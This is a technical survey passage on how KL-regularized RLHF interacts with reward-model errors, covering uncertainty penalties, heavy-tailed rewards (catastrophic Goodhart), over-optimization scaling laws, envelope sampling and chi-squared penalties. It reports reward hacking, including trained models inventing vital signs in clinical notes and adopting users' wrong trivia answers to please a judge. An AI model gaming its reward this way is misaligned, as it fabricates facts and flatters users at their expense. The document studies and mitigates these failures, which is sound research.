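*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for measuring reward uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, random dropout in a DPO model, and a Bayesian final layer that gives each reward a normal distribution. The base models were Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best, and starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The experiments did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better fine-tuned models.

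Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the ensemble with a measure of how unusual a response is. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers to GSM8K problems. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar responses, and they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. For each problem, they generated 512 responses with Llama-3.2-3B and returned the one with the highest adjusted score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

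| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the network was trained only on GSM8K problems. But on two of them, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding unusual responses than for the formula that subtracts uncertainty from a useful estimate. It also tested the penalty only for choosing among finished responses, so it doesn't show how the penalty would behave in KL-regularized fine-tuning, which already discourages unusual responses.

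*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more statistical version of the same idea, selecting the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward.

### When pessimism is a mistake

Pessimism works only if the estimated spread reflects real ignorance. Hahami and colleagues observe that the usual training data make this difficult, because a response preferred by 51% of people can get the same label as one preferred by 99%. This discards information about how confident the reward model should be. They suggest training on graded preferences instead.

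Penalizing the spread in ratings can also be wrong even when the spread is estimated accurately. If half of readers love a joke and half dislike it, more data will not reduce the variance in their ratings. A pessimistic score could still favor a bland joke with a slightly lower average rating. That may be reasonable for a cautious company, but it reflects a preference for uncontroversial answers and doesn't correct any error in the reward.

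A further objection applies when the model can learn from its mistakes. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes the approach in Levine's tutorial because it exponentiates the average of an unknown reward, which leaves out how uncertain that reward is. An agent that follows this approach may never try an action that could be the best.

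Their example has N actions. The first always earns 1, the second earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal prior probability, and the others earn slightly less than 1. An agent that will choose many times should try the second action immediately. If it earns 2, the agent has found the best action and lost nothing. If it earns −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with the first action and can choose the first action from then on. The expected total loss is 1.5.

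The second action has an average reward of 0, so an agent that exponentiates averages rarely tries it. With ten actions, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the agent tries it 1.5% of the time. Replacing the average with the action's optimistic score, 1.654, raises this to 29%. O'Donoghue and colleagues use this score in an algorithm called K-learning, which has an expected total loss of at most 2.2 in the example. The loss of the algorithm that uses averages grows at least in proportion to N, because each additional mediocre action makes the informative one less likely to be chosen.

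Optimism helps in this example because trying the action reveals its true reward. A fixed reward model gives a response the same score every time, so fine-tuning against it never reveals whether a doubtful score was right. Optimism is therefore more useful for deciding which responses people should label next, because the new labels can correct the reward model. Pessimism makes more sense for the final policy, which the company will release before anyone checks the doubtful scores.

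### Averaging over prompts

The other uncertainty concerns which prompt the user sends. A prompt resembles an environment reply that arrives before the model's first token, and the objective treats it the same way, with a plain average. The best achievable value over all prompts is

E_x[ β log Z(x) ],

where E_x is the average over the prompt distribution. A single partition function for all prompts and responses would instead give

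β log E_x[ Z(x) ].

The second quantity is at least as large as the first because the logarithm is concave. It is the highest value a model can reach if it can change the prompts as well as its responses, with the same penalty of β per nat for both. The optimal model multiplies each prompt's frequency by Z(x)/E_x[Z(x)], so prompts on which the reference model earns high rewards become more common.

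Suppose users send an easy prompt and a hard prompt equally often. The reference model answers the easy one correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. A correct answer has reward 1, a wrong answer has reward 0, and β is 0.5.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z(x) | 6.750 | 1.639 | 4.195 |
| β log Z(x) | 0.955 | 0.247 | 0.601 |
| Accuracy after ideal training | 98.5% | 45.1% | 71.8% |
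| Share of prompts in the joint optimum | 80.5% | 19.5% | 100% |

The objective's best value is 0.601, the average of the two values in its row. The joint formula gives 0.5 × log 4.195 = 0.717, the same value as for the fair coin in the first section, because the reference model is right half the time overall. The joint distribution has an accuracy of 88.1%, but part of the improvement comes from replacing hard prompts with easy ones. Users would still send both kinds of prompt equally often, so they would get correct answers 71.8% of the time.

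For any given prompt, the joint optimum has the same distribution over responses as the usual tilted policy. A network flexible enough to represent that policy for every prompt would learn the same behavior either way. The weighting matters when the network lacks the capacity to fit every prompt. Suppose one small change to the network would raise the objective by 0.05 on the easy prompt, and an alternative change would raise it by 0.10 on the hard one. The plain average favors the change that helps the hard prompt, with a gain of 0.05 against 0.025. The joint formula, which weights the prompts by their shares in the last row, favors the change that helps the easy prompt, with a gain of about 0.040 against 0.020.

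Pooled rejection sampling can introduce this weighting by accident. If a program draws the same number of responses to each prompt and keeps each one with probability exp((r − 1)/β), it keeps 91% of the responses to the easy prompt and 22% of those to the hard one. Responses to the easy prompt then make up 80.5% of the pooled training set. Keeping the same number of responses for every prompt, or giving each prompt the same total weight, restores the plain average.

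Rewards learned from preferences also make the joint distribution arbitrary. A reward model could score every response to the hard prompt 1 point higher and still predict the same preferences. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the hard prompt's Z by e², or about 7.4, and raises its share in the joint optimum from 19.5% to 64.2%. The extra point would add 0.5 to the usual objective for every policy, so the best policy under that objective would stay the same.

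## Rare high rewards and errors in the reward

The comparison with a gambler is partly right, because when β is small, a few responses with very high scores largely determine both V and the tilted policy, even if the reference model almost never produces them. If those scores are wrong, training makes the wrongly scored responses common.

### How one wrong score takes over

Since the tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of a response y by exp((r(y) − V)/β), no response can become more likely by a factor larger than

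exp((r_max − V)/β),

and the responses with the highest score, r_max, reach this limit exactly.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% and a flawed one 0.1%. The good response is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but gives the flawed response a 2.

| β | V | Largest growth factor | Good response | Flawed response | Average score |
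|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | – | 10% | 0.1% | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 6.3 | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 32 | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.501 |
| 0.25 | 0.559 | 319 | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.223 |
| 0.1 | 1.310 | 995 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.995 |

The average score keeps rising as β decreases down the table. The average true worth, which equals the probability of the good response, peaks at 0.625 when β is about 0.29 and then falls far below the reference policy's 0.10. V also becomes more sensitive to the error. Correcting the flawed response's score would lower V by 0.005 at β = 1 and by 0.54 at β = 0.1.

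The rarity of a flawed response gives little protection. The flawed response becomes more likely than the good one when β falls below its score advantage divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the good response's reference probability to its own. Here that threshold is 1/log 100, or 0.217. If the flawed response were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to 0.087.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect for a reward that is a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so the spurious part has its own tilt. An appendix gives a case where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive before training.

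### Why this is not risk-seeking

At β = 0.1, the model in the example gives the flawed response almost every time and almost always receives a 2 from the reward model, so it takes little risk. A risk-averse agent that maximized the same fixed scores would also choose the flawed response, so changing the attitude to risk would not help.

A risk-seeking gambler pays a lot for a small chance of a large prize, and the same formula explains why V is so sensitive to rare high rewards. It doesn't help when the high reward is an error, as it is here. Pessimism about uncertain scores doesn't help either if nothing marks the score as doubtful, as happens when the models in an ensemble share a bias.

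### Light and heavy tails

How much damage rare scores can do depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the upper tail heavy if, for every positive t,

exp(tx) × Pr(r > x) → ∞ as x grows.

A reward distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with Pr(r > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

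A heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β. Responses that score above x contribute at least exp(x/β) × Pr(r > x) to Z, and setting t = 1/β in the definition of a heavy tail shows that this contribution grows without limit as x increases. V is therefore infinite, and no best policy exists. If the tail is exponential, with Pr(r > x) = exp(−x/s), Z is finite as long as β is larger than s, and it then equals β/(β − s). If rewards are normally distributed, Z is finite for every positive β.

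### High scores at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues study what a KL penalty can guarantee when the score is true quality plus an error. They assume the reward depends only on the finished text, which is the deterministic case where the apparent risk-seeking is harmless.

They prove that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, some policy has an average reward above any level you choose and a KL divergence below any positive amount you choose. The proof picks a high threshold T and raises the total probability of responses scoring above T to c/T, for some constant c. It keeps their relative probabilities and scales down everything else. These responses add at least about c to the average reward, while the divergence is at most about

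(c/T) × log( 1/Pr(r > T) ).

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of T, so the divergence approaches zero as T rises. A language model can produce exactly this distribution of responses by sampling each next token from the distribution's conditional probabilities.

For the 1/x³ tail, the reference policy's average reward is 1.5. With c = 10 and T = 1,000, the new policy gives very high-scoring responses 1% of the time, and its average reward is about 16.5, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Raising T to one million leaves the average at about 16.5 but reduces the divergence to 0.0003 nats. If rewards under the reference policy instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 1.5, reaching 16.5 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

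When true quality has a light tail, a tiny divergence from the reference model can change average quality only slightly. A policy can therefore get an enormous score while being no better than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove a reassuring result for errors that have light tails and are independent of quality. Writing q for quality and ε for the error, the tilt splits into two factors:

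exp((q + ε)/β) = exp(q/β) × exp(ε/β).

If Z is finite, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality, which is the same as if the reward had no errors. As β approaches zero, average quality rises toward its upper limit, or without bound if it has none. The errors still make the policy diverge further than the improvement in quality requires. If quality and error are normal with equal variance, it diverges twice as far as necessary.

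Catastrophic Goodhart can also occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the kept responses back to that of the reference policy.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. OpenAssistant's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The results for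 Llama's text are more relevant because a reference policy generates sentences rather than random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 responses contains little information about much rarer ones, so the study also included a gradient-guided search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. By the tilting formula, β would have to fall to roughly 0.0014 before this sequence became as likely as all the ordinary responses together. The search did not cover the whole space, so it may have missed errors that are more probable under Llama.

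A model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A bound makes Z finite, but V can still be far above the average reward. Capping the 1/x³ example at a reward of 1,000 gives a V of about 979 at β = 1, although the average reward is 1.5.

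The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In a variant of one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 in between. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, the highest scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors. As β falls, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

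The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Later theory supports the emphasis on tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. Guarantees for KL-regularized learning still mostly assume light tails, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

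Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find token sequences, meaningful or not, that an eight-billion-parameter reward model overrates. When training included a KL penalty, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But these scores came from a model trained to exploit the reward, whereas Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the reference policy's scores.

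### How much optimization the data can support

Over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, can occur even with light tails. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimization in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Gao and his coauthors varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect.

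Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that learns from M comparisons and diverges by at most K nats can then improve average quality by at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K is the square-root relationship that tilting produces for normal rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average. This second limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in line with log(pM). In their idealized model with p = 1, that corresponds to a β of about 0.27σ for 600 comparisons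 and 0.19σ for 300,000.

To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from the reference model and computed the tilted policy exactly on that sample. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold reward achieved at any amount of optimization.

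With clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks under tilting with an R² between 0.970 and 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, R² was 0.947 for the smallest reward model and 0.953 for the middle one. A line in M fitted much worse, with an R² between 0.476 and 0.564 for clean labels. A line in log M fitted nearly as well as the proposed √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

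Reweighting 8,192 samples also provides little evidence about extreme errors, because it cannot produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and it leaves out any response too rare to appear in the sample. The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. In the construction that nearly attains the ceiling, the score is the average quality given the data, and optimizing it further never lowers average quality.

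### Finding the errors before training

Tilting amplifies rare errors in the reward, so people can look for these errors among the outputs that training will make more likely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model judge that experts can correct with a small number of labels. Experts usually label typical outputs of the reference model.

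Their theoretical example shows why this fails. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's outputs are bad, and that the judge scores them 1 point above the good output when they should score 1 point below it. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.04, but the tilted policy produces bad outputs more than half the time once β is below 0.218. If there are many different bad outputs, finding them all by sampling from the reference model takes about 100 times as many labels as the best sampling method.

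Their remedy, envelope sampling, has four steps:

1. Train a temporary model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample from the temporary model, favoring outputs to which it gives low probability.
3. Have experts label these outputs, and correct the judge.
4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

For each output, the "envelope" is the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a set distance of the judge's. Sampling outputs to label in proportion to the envelope minimizes the worst-case coverage factor C, which is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability of being labeled. If the true and corrected rewards are both within that distance of the judge's, the trained policy's shortfall on the true objective is at most C/(2β) times the variance of the corrected reward's remaining error on the labeled distribution.

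In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert physicians, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions based on just eight labeled notes. The table shows the results after 128 updates of direct preference optimization, averaged over three runs.

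| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. The quality scores also come from another language model, not from physicians.

The second experiment computed the tilt exactly. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. Tilting toward a judge that rewarded agreement, at β = 0.25, raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took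 about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 samples from the original model.

Sampling from the temporary model without reweighting also works when the judge overrates all bad outputs equally. Dandapanthula and colleagues find that reweighting matters when the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others. Reweighting also helps when the judge underrates typical good outputs, because the temporary model avoids them.

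### Penalties other than KL

Another approach is to change the penalty so that the probability of rare responses cannot grow so fast. Raising β is a crude alternative. *ARMOR* raised it to 1.0 as a stress test, and training stagnated.

The leading candidate is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, the penalty that appeared earlier as a side effect of replacing log Z with an average reward. It depends on the squared probability ratio instead of its logarithm. With a penalty of β/2 times χ², the best policy is

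π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{ 0, (r(y) − τ)/β },

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probabilities now grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the example with the flawed response, no choice of β under a KL penalty makes the good response more than 62.5% likely. Under the χ² penalty it reaches 98% at β = 0.102, with the flawed response at 2%. The protection has limits. At β = 0.001 the flawed response takes over completely, and if its score were 100 instead of 2, the good response could reach only 50%, although a KL penalty would manage just 10%.

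The case for χ² also rests on a standard inequality. If e(y) is the error in the score of response y, then

E_π[e] ≤ √( E_ref[e²] × (1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) ).

A reward model's typical error on reference responses therefore limits its average error on the new policy's responses if the χ² divergence is small. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the heavy-tailed example with T equal to one million, the policy's KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million.

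Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea to modify direct preference optimization. They add the probability ratio to the log-ratio in the loss, which corresponds to penalizing both χ² and KL. For rewards between 0 and R, the largest growth factor is then 1 + R/β, up to a constant, instead of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of 22,000. They prove that the method competes with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, even if coverage elsewhere is poor. However, the best β depends on unknown quantities, and they have no method for choosing it from data. A default choice gives a weaker guarantee.

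*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested χ² penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, as well as in RLHF. The penalties applied to changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. They were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. The supporting theory assumes a correlation ρ between the score and true reward under the reference policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty weight in that theory is √(1 − ρ²) times the score's standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, the weight is still 0.44 standard deviations.

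Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi divergences, a family in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They proved that for orders above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with penalties of orders 2 to 10. The results were similar for the token-sequence attack.

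This comparison favors the higher orders because all the runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger, and some of their benefit may come from strength alone. The heavy tails in the main experiment were artificial. Changing the penalty also does little about errors in common responses. If a reward model overrates long answers and half of the reference model's answers are long, a policy can give only long answers while at most doubling the probability of any answer.

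The final policy also depends on the path training takes. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resetting the reference model and lowering β had the same effect on the score that training optimizes, but resetting led to significantly higher true reward.
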